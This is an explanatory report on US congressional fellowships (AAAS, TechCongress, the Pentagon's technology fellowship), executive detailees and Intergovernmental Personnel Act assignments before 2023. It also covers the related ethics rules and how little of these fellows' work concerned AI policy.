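# Fellowships and Detailees That Placed Technologists in the US Government Before 2023, and What They Did for AI Policy

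## Why Congress and federal agencies borrowed technical staff

The US government often borrows technical expertise instead of hiring it. Scientists, engineers and other specialists join a congressional office or federal agency for a year or two, while a scientific society, foundation, university or another agency usually pays some or all of their salary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent fellows to Congress since 1973, and the nonprofit TechCongress places computer scientists and engineers there. Federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship, which the Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs. These programs became more important in 2023, when Congress and the White House turned their attention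 to artificial intelligence and few permanent congressional staff had any technical training.

### What congressional staff do, and who decides

Every senator and representative has a personal office, and every committee has a separate staff. In a personal office, a legislative director manages policy work and legislative assistants divide up the issues. The Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that does research for members, analyzed job advertisements in *Congressional Staff* (2025) to find out what members expect of these staff. A legislative assistant may cover one to nine issues. The job includes drafting bills and amendments, writing memos, floor statements and talking points, answering constituents' letters, and meeting advocacy groups. More senior assistants also write questions for members to ask at hearings. Most of the advertisements asked for knowledge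 of the legislative process and two years or less of relevant experience on Capitol Hill.

Congressional members' offices are small. Pontius and Bullock (2003), in *Congressional Staff*, reported averages of 15 people in a House office and 35 in a Senate office, with about a third of personal staff working in the district or state. An office of that size can't keep a specialist for every subject, so technology tends to be one of several subjects a staffer covers.

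Committee staff can specialize more. They plan hearings, brief members, draft and analyze bills, write committee reports and help at markups, the sessions where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Pontius and Bullock put the average staff size at 68 for a House committee and 46 for a Senate committee.

Members of Congress make the decisions. Each member controls hiring and assigns work in their personal office, and a committee's chair has similar authority over its staff. An aide may write an entire bill, but only a member can introduce it or vote on it, and the finished text carries the member's name. This makes it hard to trace what any one aide contributed, whether the aide is a fellow or a permanent employee.

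### The Office of Technology Assessment

For about two decades Congress had its own agency for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The idea grew out of members' complaints throughout the 1960s that most of the scientists who advised them worked for the executive branch, often for the programs that wanted money. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." Congress created OTA that October. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) gives the fullest account of how it worked and why it closed.

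The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the OTA's director, who had no vote. A committee chair could request a study, either alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. OTA staff then gathered outside experts, hired contractors and wrote a report on the technology's likely effects, without recommending a policy.

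Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million (about $33.4 million in 2019 dollars) in fiscal year 1995. From 1985 on, the law capped its staff at 143, though contractors did much of the work. The OTA produced about 750 publications over its lifetime, including full assessments, background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings.

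Critics complained that the office was slow, since a study could take 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after the vote it was meant to inform. Some conservatives also thought it was biased. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, and Senator Jesse Helms attacked its work on President Reagan's proposed missile shield. In 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers, the most influential argument was that the OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee for Congress's own budget, praised the OTA's professionals but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, could do the same work. Representative Amo Houghton tried to save part of the office by moving most of its analysts and about $15 million to the Congressional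 Research Service, but he failed, and Congress provided $3.6 million to shut the OTA down.

GAO's record after the OTA lost its funding counts against the duplication argument. GAO published its pilot technology assessment, on biometrics at the border, in November 2002, and had completed only 16 assessments by 2019. The OTA's 750 publications aren't a fair comparison, because many were shorter papers. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, which has since grown to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, and advocates still want Congress to fund it again.

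Even if OTA had survived, it would have left a gap. Its staff gave briefings and informal advice, but it mainly produced long studies, which a legislative assistant with a vote that week had no authority to order. A fellow in the same office can answer a question the same afternoon.

### How few technologists Congress had

Committee staffs shrank in the same period. *Don't Sweat the Details!* (Mills and Selin, 2017) counts 2,233 House committee staff in 1992 and 1,262 in 2014. Mills and Selin attribute much of the fall to cuts under Newt Gingrich, who became speaker in 1995 and moved control over information and decisions from committees to party leaders. Senate committees lost less, but they had fewer staff in 2014 than in the late 1970s. Experienced staff also kept leaving for lobbying firms, which offered better pay and shorter hours.

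The best-known estimate of the number of technical staff in Congress comes from Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress. In *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* (2021), his written testimony to a House committee on modernizing Congress, Moore estimated that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff, or less than 0.6 percent, had a background and training in technology.

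This number deserves some caution. Moore called it his "best estimate" and did not explain how he arrived at it. He also ran a fellowship program and was asking Congress to do more for such programs. There was no official count to check the number against, and Congress did not even keep a full list of its fellows. Moore asked for a public register of them. Still, even if the true number were ten times his estimate, technologists would make up only 6 percent of legislative staff.

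Moore also described running into the shortage in 2013, when he was an aide to Representative Henry Waxman and had to recommend a vote on a bill about sharing cybersecurity information. He needed to know what it meant for a company or agency to "anonymize" data, but he found nobody on Capitol Hill who could help, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. He thought plenty of technologists were willing to serve, but few came in through the usual routes to a congressional job, which were unpaid internships, campaign work and personal connections.

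Federal agencies had more technical staff than Congress but also struggled to recruit. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) noted that agencies must compete with companies, universities and research centers for people with scientific and technical skills. GAO has listed federal workforce management, including skills gaps, as high-risk since 2001. The 2022 report examined IPA assignments at the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA. All four had used them to bring in leading scientists and professors to run complex technical projects, but people on these assignments made up less than 1 percent of each agency's civilian workforce in any given year.

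### Fellows, detailees and IPA assignments

Borrowed staff may sit at neighboring desks and do much the same work under quite different legal arrangements.

| | Fellow | Detailee | Person on an IPA assignment to an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | The sponsor or their usual employer, not the host office | The home agency | The home university, nonprofit or other body, unless the agency gives them a temporary appointment |
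| Who pays | Usually the sponsor | Usually the home agency | Either side or both, by negotiation |
| Who supervises | The host office | The committee or agency that borrows them | Normally the host agency, under a written agreement |
| Usual length | One or two years | Up to one year on a House committee | Up to two years, with a possible extension of two more |

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone who works temporarily in a House office through an established mid-career education program while a sponsoring employer keeps paying them. The educational purpose matters legally because both chambers otherwise forbid using private money or free labor for official work. House members may choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices. Fellows should not do work that benefits their sponsor,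 beyond what they learn from it. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* similarly bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. If a fellow stays longer than four weeks and the money comes from outside the federal government, the supervising senator must also publicly report who pays the fellow and how much.

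A detailee to Congress works for a committee while remaining on an executive agency's payroll. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* limits a detail to 12 months or the end of the two-year Congress, whichever comes first. House committees don't have to reimburse the agency, but a committee's detailees may not exceed 10 percent of its permanent staff ceiling. The Senate has no such cap. Federal law specifically provides for details to committees, but not for details to personal offices.

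Mills and Selin interviewed 12 committee staff directors and three detailees about how committees borrow agency staff. Most often a committee asks for a particular official whose work it already knows, but agencies are reluctant to give up their best people. One Senate staff director told cabinet secretaries that the detailees on the committee's investigations unit could be "doing other things or investigating your agency," and said the committee always got the person it wanted in the end. Agencies also benefit because the detailee learns how Congress works and gives them a contact on the committee.

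The number of detailees more than quadrupled over the two decades in which committee staffs shrank, but replacing lost employees may not fully explain the increase. Mills and Selin found that committees used more detailees when more interest groups were active on their issues, but found only weak or contradictory evidence that detailee use was linked to the amount of legislation or oversight a committee took on.

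**IPA assignments** can run in either direction, but the ones relevant here brought outside experts into agencies. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel rules, a person must have held a career position with the home organization for at least 90 days before the assignment begins. The agency and the home organization sign an agreement that covers pay, duties and supervision, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Someone on an assignment can lead a project and assign work to federal employees, but can't rate their performance or discipline them. OPM tells agencies not to offer these people permanent jobs, while a congressional office may hire a fellow.

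The labels "fellow" and "detailee" overlap. For example, a State Department officer in the Pearson Fellowship typically does a legislative assistant's job in Congress. The officer is called a fellow, but the government pays the salary and the arrangement looks much like a detail.

### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Like the foundation, many of them consider catastrophic risks from advanced AI one of the most important problems.

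### Events that raised demand for AI expertise

- **November 30, 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free.
- **May 16, 2023:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed that a government agency license the most capable AI systems.
- **September 13, 2023:** Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators with technology executives, researchers, and labor and civil rights leaders.
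- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave agencies across the government new tasks, many with deadlines of a year or less.

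## Congressional fellowships from AAAS to TechCongress, 1973 to 2022

### The AAAS fellowships

Scientific societies began sending members to work in Congress in 1973, within a year of the law that created the OTA. Scribner and Shoaf recalled in *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows* that AAAS and the American Physical Society chose their first fellows that spring. By then, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had a fellow working with Congress, and the electrical engineers' society was choosing one. AAAS's first class had seven people, according to its *Program History*.

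AAAS trains the congressional fellows and manages their placement, but other societies sponsor many of them. About 25 societies took part in 1995, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which has sponsored one fellow a year since 1988. By 2019 more than 30 societies took part, including some as far from computing as the Society for Research in Child Development.

Applicants need a doctorate, unless they are engineers with a master's degree and at least three years of professional experience. AAAS accepts doctorates in fields ranging from engineering, computing and mathematics to medicine and the social sciences, according to a 2019 memo by Congressional Research Service librarians that Moore attached to his testimony. Applicants generally have to be US citizens, and federal employees can't apply. The fellowship lasts a year, from September through August.

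Fellows bound for Congress usually attend about two weeks of orientation and then look for an office much as they would look for a job, except that they cost the office nothing. IEEE-USA's *General Information*, the electrical engineers' guide for their own fellows, describes how they visit offices that interest them, interview, and choose among the offers.

The fiftieth class, which started in September 2022, was the largest up to then, according to AAAS's *STPF ushers in 50th anniversary with its largest fellowship class* (2022). Morgan State University's *Morgan State Graduate and Faculty Selected* lists only 31 of the class's 300 fellows in Congress, with 268 in 19 federal agencies and departments and one at the Federal Judicial Center, which trains judges.

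AAAS sent about one fellow in ten to Congress, and it selected mainly for advanced training in any science. A software engineer with only a bachelor's degree couldn't apply, even after ten years at a technology company. An office that took an AAAS fellow might get a psychologist or a seismologist.

### How TechCongress started and who paid for it

Moore founded TechCongress to bring software engineers and other technologists into Congress. He had looked for such people in 2013, when the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act stumped him, and found none.

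Moore held his first fundraising meetings in January 2015 and expected money by March or April, but it didn't arrive until November, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of his funders. A crowdfunding campaign brought in about $8,000. Moore thought the sum mattered little, but the campaign led to a profile in the *Washington Post*, which helped him reach the Ford Foundation and other funders. It also helped him find a host in New America, a Washington think tank that gave TechCongress operational support until it became independent.

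The first two fellows started nine-month terms in January 2016. More than 200 people had applied in three weeks, according to New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016). John Costello, who had researched Chinese cyber and defense policy, joined the Republican staff of a House subcommittee on information technology. JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, mostly working on privacy, joined the Democratic staff of a House health subcommittee. Part of the initial money came from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who gave a seed grant to the New America institute that ran TechCongress and was planning several similar projects.

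Foundations paid for most of what followed. The Knight Foundation had already contributed through NetGain, a partnership of five foundations. In November 2018 it gave another $1 million so that TechCongress could grow from six fellows to 16 by 2020, according to its *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress* (2018). The Ford Foundation gave $1.05 million for the two years from July 2019, and the Hewlett Foundation's *New America* grant record shows another $250,000 in October 2019. In May 2022 Knight added $2.5 million, with which TechCongress planned to expand from 16 fellows a year to 24.

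Fellows gave up a good deal of income. The 2019 stipend was equivalent to $80,000 a year, plus up to $400 a month for health insurance and moving and travel allowances, according to Ulearngo's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship in US Congress, 2019*, a repost of the call for applications. Moore testified that some applicants were willing to take six-figure pay cuts. The lower pay doesn't seem to have limited recruitment much, since 865 technologists applied to his programs in the year before his April 2021 testimony.

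Moore at first expected technologists to spend a year on hard problems and then go back to industry, but after a few classes he decided that they became much more useful the longer they stayed. He told Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow's output triples every year, so that someone in a fourth year produces 27 times as much as in the first. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it made getting fellows to stay the program's main goal.

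By May 2022 TechCongress had placed 65 fellows, and Congress had kept about 20 of them, according to a FedScoop article that TechCongress reposted. The new Knight money was supposed to help place about 120 more, of whom about 40 would stay. TechCongress appears to have added the 20 and the 40 to get its goal of 60 technologists in Congress by 2026. Moore thinks Congress needs that many to have one present whenever members or staff discuss policy. But the total would reach 60 only if none of them left, and congressional staff leave often.

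### Independence from parties and funders

TechCongress' *About Us* sets out rules that go beyond what Congress requires. The program takes no money from technology companies or any other corporation. Its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow, how the fellows are trained or where they work. The program takes no positions on policy, and it rejects applicants who seem to have a narrow agenda. The ban on corporate money doesn't apply to people who made their money in technology, so it wouldn't have excluded money from Hoffman.

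TechCongress also limits how much of its budget can come from one funder. The limit is 20 percent in an older version of its statement and 25 percent in the current one. Neither gives the date it took effect. Ford's grant averaged $525,000 a year, so a 20 percent limit could have held in those two years only if the annual budget was at least $2.6 million.

The program says it has placed equal numbers of fellows in Republican and Democratic offices in "recent years." The early classes may have leaned Democratic. The evaluation described below lists host offices for ten fellows from 2016 to 2018, of whom six worked for Democrats and four for Republicans.

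### From application to host office

TechCongress has published its procedure for the class that starts in January 2027. The first fellows in 2016 also had an orientation followed by a search for an office, but the details may have changed since then. TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* and TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describe these steps:

1. Applicants write one essay on their qualifications, another on their motivation, and a memo on a technology policy question. They also send the names of two references and a résumé with their own name removed.
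2. A panel scores the anonymous applications on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technical ideas to people without technical training.
3. The best candidates have a 20-minute interview, and some go on to a 45-minute one. TechCongress checks references and makes offers. Selection takes eight to ten weeks in all.
4. Fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependent.
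5. Orientation lasts three weeks. Fellows learn about floor procedure, committee jurisdictions, memo writing and oversight letters, and then meet academics, advocacy groups and technology companies.
6. Fellows spend about three weeks finding an office.

In the last step, fellows are matched with offices. TechCongress emails the fellows' names and biographies to offices in both chambers, and fellows also approach offices themselves. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* says that offices may interview as many fellows as they like but should make one offer at a time, which the fellow can refuse. Placements don't need TechCongress' approval. An office can't contribute to the stipend, and it normally can't host fellows two years in a row, because a fellow isn't supposed to replace a regular employee. The supervisor doesn't have to report back once the fellow starts work.

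This leaves TechCongress with little control over which issues its fellows work on, and fellows can't be sure what they will work on either. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, according to Qoshe's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress had placed 140 people in total by 2026, according to the same source.

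### What an evaluation found in 2018

The most detailed account of the early fellows' work is David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation he carried out to answer Moore's questions about the program. Shorr interviewed ten of the 13 fellows TechCongress had placed by then: both from 2016, three from 2017 and five from 2018. He waited until the 2018 fellows were in their third month. He also interviewed seven senior staff, four Democrats and three Republicans, who had supervised eight of the ten fellows.

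Shorr asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy. Seven had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, and five had sat in on office meetings with lobbyists and other visitors. Three had organized or attended roundtables, and three had written internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills. One fellow each mentioned working on resolutions, working on amendments, commissioning studies, and finding information for colleagues on deadline.

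Letters were popular partly because fellows could learn to write them quickly, but fellows disagreed about how much letters achieved. One said that they "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do," while another thought an office that cared about an issue should legislate. Bills took longer and were hard to pass. One fellow worked on amendments because the underlying bills already had a good chance of becoming law.

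Technical knowledge may have helped most in office meetings. Fellows and supervisors both said it was useful to have someone in the room who could tell whether a visitor's technical claims were true. In 2013 Moore had only a lobbyist to ask, but an office with a fellow could check a lobbyist's claims.

In seven of ten cases, the people Shorr interviewed said the office took a fellow because of the member's committee assignments or, for committee staff, the committee's jurisdiction. This affected fellows' work, because a technologist with a background in one field could easily land in an office whose committee dealt with another. One fellow told Shorr that he worried about being overconfident on technical subjects outside his expertise.

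New fellows got up to speed surprisingly quickly. Several took on substantial work within two months, and one noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. They mostly had to learn which ideas were practical. A supervisor said fellows often judged an idea on its merits without asking whether voters back home would notice or care. One of the fellows with the most policy experience credited success more to a background in activism than to technical skill.

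Another supervisor compared TechCongress fellows favorably with AAAS fellows, who in that person's experience struggled to work outside their research specialty and knew less about how government works. This is one person's view from an evaluation done for TechCongress, so it is weak evidence about the AAAS program, which has thousands of alumni.

The evaluation as a whole has similar limits. Shorr wrote that it "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness," and he put his suggestions for TechCongress's operations in a separate confidential report. He treated the program's success as already evident from its placements, its reputation and the satisfaction of fellows and host offices. He also pointed to two fellows who became staff in their host offices, Chris Soghoian with Senator Ron Wyden and Sunmin Kim with Senator Brian Schatz. The evaluation had no comparison group,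 and all seven supervisors came from offices that had chosen to take a fellow. It documents the fellows' daily work well but is weak evidence of whether that work changed policy.

TechCongress makes larger claims elsewhere, saying that its fellows helped change defense procurement rules in favor of startups, draft a House antitrust report on technology monopolies and pass the OPEN Government Data Act. It doesn't say how much the fellows contributed in each case. The clearest example is probably the Congressional Digital Service, because the fellows built something themselves. During the pandemic, a team of fellows worked with the House committee on modernization to improve the House's own technology, and the House made the service permanent in January 2022. TechCongress is more modest with applicants, telling them that a fellow rarely gets a bill passed.

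### Ethics rules for fellows with outside pay

In March 1977, the House banned private support for its official work. A commission on House administration had concluded that corporations and businessmen should not be able to pay for official business, and had called for a "wall" between official and private money. In May, the House ethics committee extended the ban to free labor, since a donated worker helps an office just as donated money does. It exempted educational programs, such as these fellowships, that mainly benefit the participant and don't give special interests an undue advantage.

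This exception allows corporate sponsors. In one example, the House Ethics Committee describes a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, keeps paying her while she spends a year with the House Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her as long as she doesn't work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. TechCongress's refusal of corporate money is much stricter than the House rule.

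TechCongress fellows don't fit the House's definition of a fellow very well, because they generally live on a stipend rather than a salary from their usual employer. This seems to make little difference in practice, because another of the House ethics committee's examples allows a visiting fellow to live on a stipend from an educational program. The Senate's definition is clearer, because it explicitly includes people on a fellowship from an outside organization such as a foundation (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021).

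Paid fellows in the House have to follow the same conduct and gift rules as employees, but the House Ethics Committee admits that it technically can't enforce House rules against people who aren't employees. It recommends that offices have fellows agree to behave in a way that reflects well on the House. A 1990 letter from the committee to all House members also forbids fellows to use business cards that suggest the House employs them. Criminal law applies regardless, and it bars paid fellows from representing anyone before a federal agency.

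The Senate requires more paperwork. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The rule on outside pay in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report on fellows when the work begins, and the Senate Ethics Committee requires further reports every quarter and when the fellow leaves. Fellows paid above a certain threshold must also disclose their finances, but that threshold was $150,160 in 2025, far above the stipend TechCongress offered in 2019. According to Project On Government Oversight's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, the House has no equivalent rule on reporting outside pay. Moore's proposed public register would have filled that gap.

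The Senate's restriction on what fellows may work on is less clear. One version covers fellows funded mainly by one source, and it probably would not apply to a program in which no funder provides more than 25 percent of the money. But in the same guidance, the Senate Ethics Committee also says that fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their program. Read literally, this could stop a foundation that cares about technology policy from paying for a fellow who works on it. The committee lets the supervising senator decide whether a program is mainly educational.

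Offices want fellows because they are free and useful, which is hard to reconcile with that test. Shorr describes a fellow who, after their closest collaborator left the office, did that person's job until the office found a replacement. The fellow no doubt learned a lot, but this is close to what the rules are meant to prevent. The Senate Ethics Committee says a fellowship shouldn't be a way to perform "core functions of Senate employees."

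### The Technology and National Security Fellowship

Congress also created a government-funded program, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The law allows the Secretary of Defense to place people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in one-year positions at the Defense Department or in congressional offices that focus on defense. Fellows who go to Congress need at least three years of relevant work experience. They count as federal employees during the year and earn roughly a GS-10 salary, a middle grade on the federal pay scale. Because the government pays them, the Senate's reporting rule for outside pay doesn't apply to them.

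Moore told Congress that the program followed the TechCongress model. The National Security Innovation Network, the Pentagon office in charge of it, instead wrote in its *Technology and National Security Fellowship* advertisement that it was modeled on the Presidential Innovation Fellowship, which brings technologists into federal agencies. Both accounts can be true, since the congressional placements resemble TechCongress and the government salary resembles the presidential program.

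National Security Innovation Network's *New NSIN fellowship will connect top tech talent with key policy makers* (2020) invited applications in April and promised placements in both the Pentagon and Congress, but few fellows went to Congress. The National Security Innovation Network (2020) announced the first six fellows that October. Only one, the biomedical engineer Naren Chaudry, went to Capitol Hill, where he joined the office of Representative Tim Ryan, a member of the subcommittee that funds the military. For 2022, the National Security Innovation Network (2022) made offers to nine of 61 applicants. It profiled six of them, all in Defense Department offices, and did not name host offices for the other three.

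The law's stated aim was to increase the number of technically trained national security professionals "employed by the Department," so a tilt toward the Pentagon isn't surprising. A senator's office that wanted a technologist was still more likely to get one through TechCongress.

### How much of this work concerned AI

AI was a small part of these fellows' work before 2023. In 2018, Shorr listed the issues they had worked on as encryption, biometric privacy, self-driving vehicles and drones, health information technology, and government hacking. The list doesn't include AI as a separate subject, though self-driving vehicles depend on it. A few months later, the Knight Foundation listed eight issues, including "AI ethics," election security, data privacy, and gene editing. The Hewlett Foundation gave a similar list in 2019. None of these lists shows how much time fellows spent on each issue.

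More people with AI experience arrived in 2021. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* introduced six mid-career fellows, two or three of whom had worked on AI, depending on what counts as AI work. Ellie Sakhaee had a doctorate in computer engineering and had built AI systems. B Cavello had run programs on AI and labor at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and went on to work for Senator Wyden. Hakan Seyalıoğlu was a cryptographer who had also deployed large machine learning systems at Google.

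The host office decided what a fellow worked on. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the assignments of fellows who started in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. David Zhang worked on data privacy, content moderation and misinformation for Representative Lori Trahan. Zeena Nisar covered biotechnology, China and export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Colin Aamot handled government technology, competition and energy for Representative Darrell Issa.

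AAAS didn't set up a group of AI fellows until 2023. The Pentagon's fellowship had a few placements that dealt directly with AI, but they were outside Congress. Chris Painter, a machine learning engineer, joined the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020. In 2022 Jason Kurz, a mathematician, went to the Air Force Research Laboratory to build a machine learning model for solving equations about heat and diffusion, research that had little connection to AI policy.

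## Assignments to agencies under the 1970 personnel act

Congressional offices can host fellows only because the ethics rules make an exception for educational programs, but federal agencies have a statute for the purpose, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It lets an agency bring in a professor or a nonprofit's employee for up to four years while the home employer keeps paying them. Several people who worked on federal AI policy arrived this way, including Lynne Parker, who led the National AI Initiative under President Biden, and Ben Buchanan, later the White House's special adviser on AI.

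Congress passed the 1970 act to help state and local governments. *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford study of the act's history, law and use (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), describes how the federal government was then giving states and cities large sums to run new programs and worried that they lacked capable managers. In the first years, most assignments sent federal employees to advise mayors and state legislators. After 1975, most assignments brought people into the federal government, and by the late 1980s nearly nine in ten of those people were academics. Congress opened the program to nonprofits in 1978 and to federally funded research centers in 1994.

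### How an assignment works

The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* allows federal agencies to exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities, associations of governments or public officials, and federally funded research centers. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Companies aren't eligible, so an agency can't use the law to borrow an engineer directly from Google.

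The agency has to certify that a nonprofit meets this test. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), based on a placement program the Partnership ran from 2021 to 2023, explains that the agency looks at the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax status, and how its activities relate to public management. An agency can certify a nonprofit only when it has a particular candidate in mind, but the certification is permanent, and other agencies may rely on it.

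Agencies don't have to advertise these posts. They and the candidates usually find each other through personal contacts, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The 90-day rule is awkward for a nonprofit that recruits people to lend to the government, since it has to employ them for that long first.

The agency, the home organization and the assignee all approve a written agreement, which covers the conflict-of-interest laws that apply. Either organization can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the assignee loses their job at the home organization.

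The agreement also specifies one of two forms. Under an appointment, the assignee becomes a federal employee for nearly all purposes and earns a federal salary. Under a detail, which is much more common, the assignee legally remains the home organization's employee. A detail has two advantages for the agency. A professor on detail can keep a university salary above the federal pay scale, which had a top base rate of $152,771 in 2023. A detailee also might not count against the agency's staff ceiling, as the government's chief auditor decided in a 1974 case about state employees.

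The two organizations then negotiate who pays. In theory the one that benefits more pays more, and the Partnership for Public Service suggests presuming that the side that requested the assignment benefits more. A foundation can also cover some or all of the cost, which is how private donors come to fund government work.

The head of the agency decides whether to extend an assignment beyond the first two years. Federal employees who go out on assignment must promise to work in the civil service afterward for as long as they were away. The law does not require this promise from people coming in, who are supposed to go back to their old jobs.

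### The ethics rules

Assignees have to follow federal ethics law even if the government pays them nothing. Cui and colleagues go through four sections of the criminal code that matter most:

| Section | What it forbids | How it affects an assignee |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Taking pay for representing someone in a matter in which the government has a direct interest | Applies, with more leeway for some short-term staff |
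| 205 | Pressing claims against the government, or acting as someone's agent in such a matter | Applies, with the same leeway |
| 208 | Working on a particular matter in which the assignee or the home organization has a financial interest | Applies, and causes the most trouble, because the assignee still has an outside employer |
| 209 | Taking a salary for government work from anyone but the government | Doesn't block pay from the home organization, because the 1970 act provides for it |

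Section 208 leaves a large gap for policy work because it covers only "particular matters", which focus on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them. A grant to one laboratory is a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects many different interests isn't. A further exemption lets people on leave from a university help write general rules that affect the university along with everyone else, but it doesn't extend to people from nonprofits.

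The law barely addresses how much authority an assignee can have, and agencies disagree. The housing department doesn't let detailees supervise federal employees, while the US Geological Survey does. The Partnership for Public Service advises that detailees can't sign documents or issue grants or policies. But in 2021 the Justice Department put a detailee, Pamela Karlan, in charge of its Civil Rights Division for several months while it waited for the Senate to confirm a permanent head. Other assignees at the department have signed settlements and consent decrees.

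Cui and colleagues think most assignments are constitutionally safe but a few senior ones may not be. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority is an "officer" and must be appointed by a department head or someone higher. Most assignees have temporary, custom-made jobs, so they are not officers. When an assignee fills an existing senior post, Cui and colleagues recommend that the department head personally approve the agreement, a task agencies often delegate to a lower official.

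### Why the act doesn't cover most congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that the act also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. This appears to be wrong for fellows in the offices of senators, representatives and committees. The act allows assignments to a "Federal agency," which the U.S. Code defines with a list. The list includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that belong to Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the defunct OTA. It doesn't include members' offices or committees.

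The definition lets OPM add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress and could hardly be called an agency. So a university researcher could join the Congressional Budget Office on an IPA assignment, but would need to enter a senator's office as a fellow under the Senate's own rules.

An assignee at an agency has a signed agreement and is subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest laws in the table. A fellow in a senator's office is subject to the Senate's ethics rules instead. Those rules require disclosure of who pays, so the Senate is more open about funding than the agencies are.

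### What the Stanford study found

Cui and colleagues could not find a current list of assignees, so they built a sample of about 175 from news articles and records that agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of the records came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Energy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department. They also interviewed current and former officials and used budget documents and older audits. The sample depends on which agencies people happened to ask about, so it can't show how common assignments are across the government.

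The study's figures for individual agencies vary enormously:

| Where | When | IPA assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government | Fiscal year 2000 | 1,386 agreements in effect, plus more than 850 special ones approved by the Indian Health Service |
| National Science Foundation | 1989 | 58 people |
| National Science Foundation | 2022 | 12.3 percent of full-time-equivalent staff |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | From a 2015 review | About half of staff |
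| OSTP | January 2021 to August 2022 | 32 assignments |
| Environmental Protection Agency | June 2016 to May 2019 | 18 people |

People on these assignments make up a far larger share of staff at the National Science Foundation than at four other agencies, where GAO found they were less than 1 percent. The foundation's share is higher because it rotates working scientists through its staff to keep up with their fields. The only government-wide total of assignments is more than 20 years old.

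The study sorts assignments into four types. The original type sent federal staff to state, local and tribal governments and has largely disappeared. The second fills ordinary staff positions, as at the National Science Foundation. Agencies have also used this type to start an office before it has money to hire. For example, everyone on the original staff of President Obama's behavioral science team was on an IPA assignment. In the third type, an assignee takes a leadership post, often while an administration waits for Senate confirmation. In the fourth, an assignee works on a defined project, often part-time, such as analyzing tax records for the Internal Revenue Service as an economist.

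Parker held a leadership post while on assignment at OSTP and issued recommendations for strengthening AI research in the United States. The Department of Veterans Affairs also appears to have recruited its first AI director, Gil Alterovitz, under the act, but this is an inference from biographies that describe him as still a professor.

Nobody seems to know how the government and other parties split the cost. Cui and colleagues write that many academics come without reimbursement or on a cost-sharing basis. The Partnership for Public Service calls agreements without any reimbursement "exceptionally rare." Both can be true if most agreements split the cost, but neither source gives a count.

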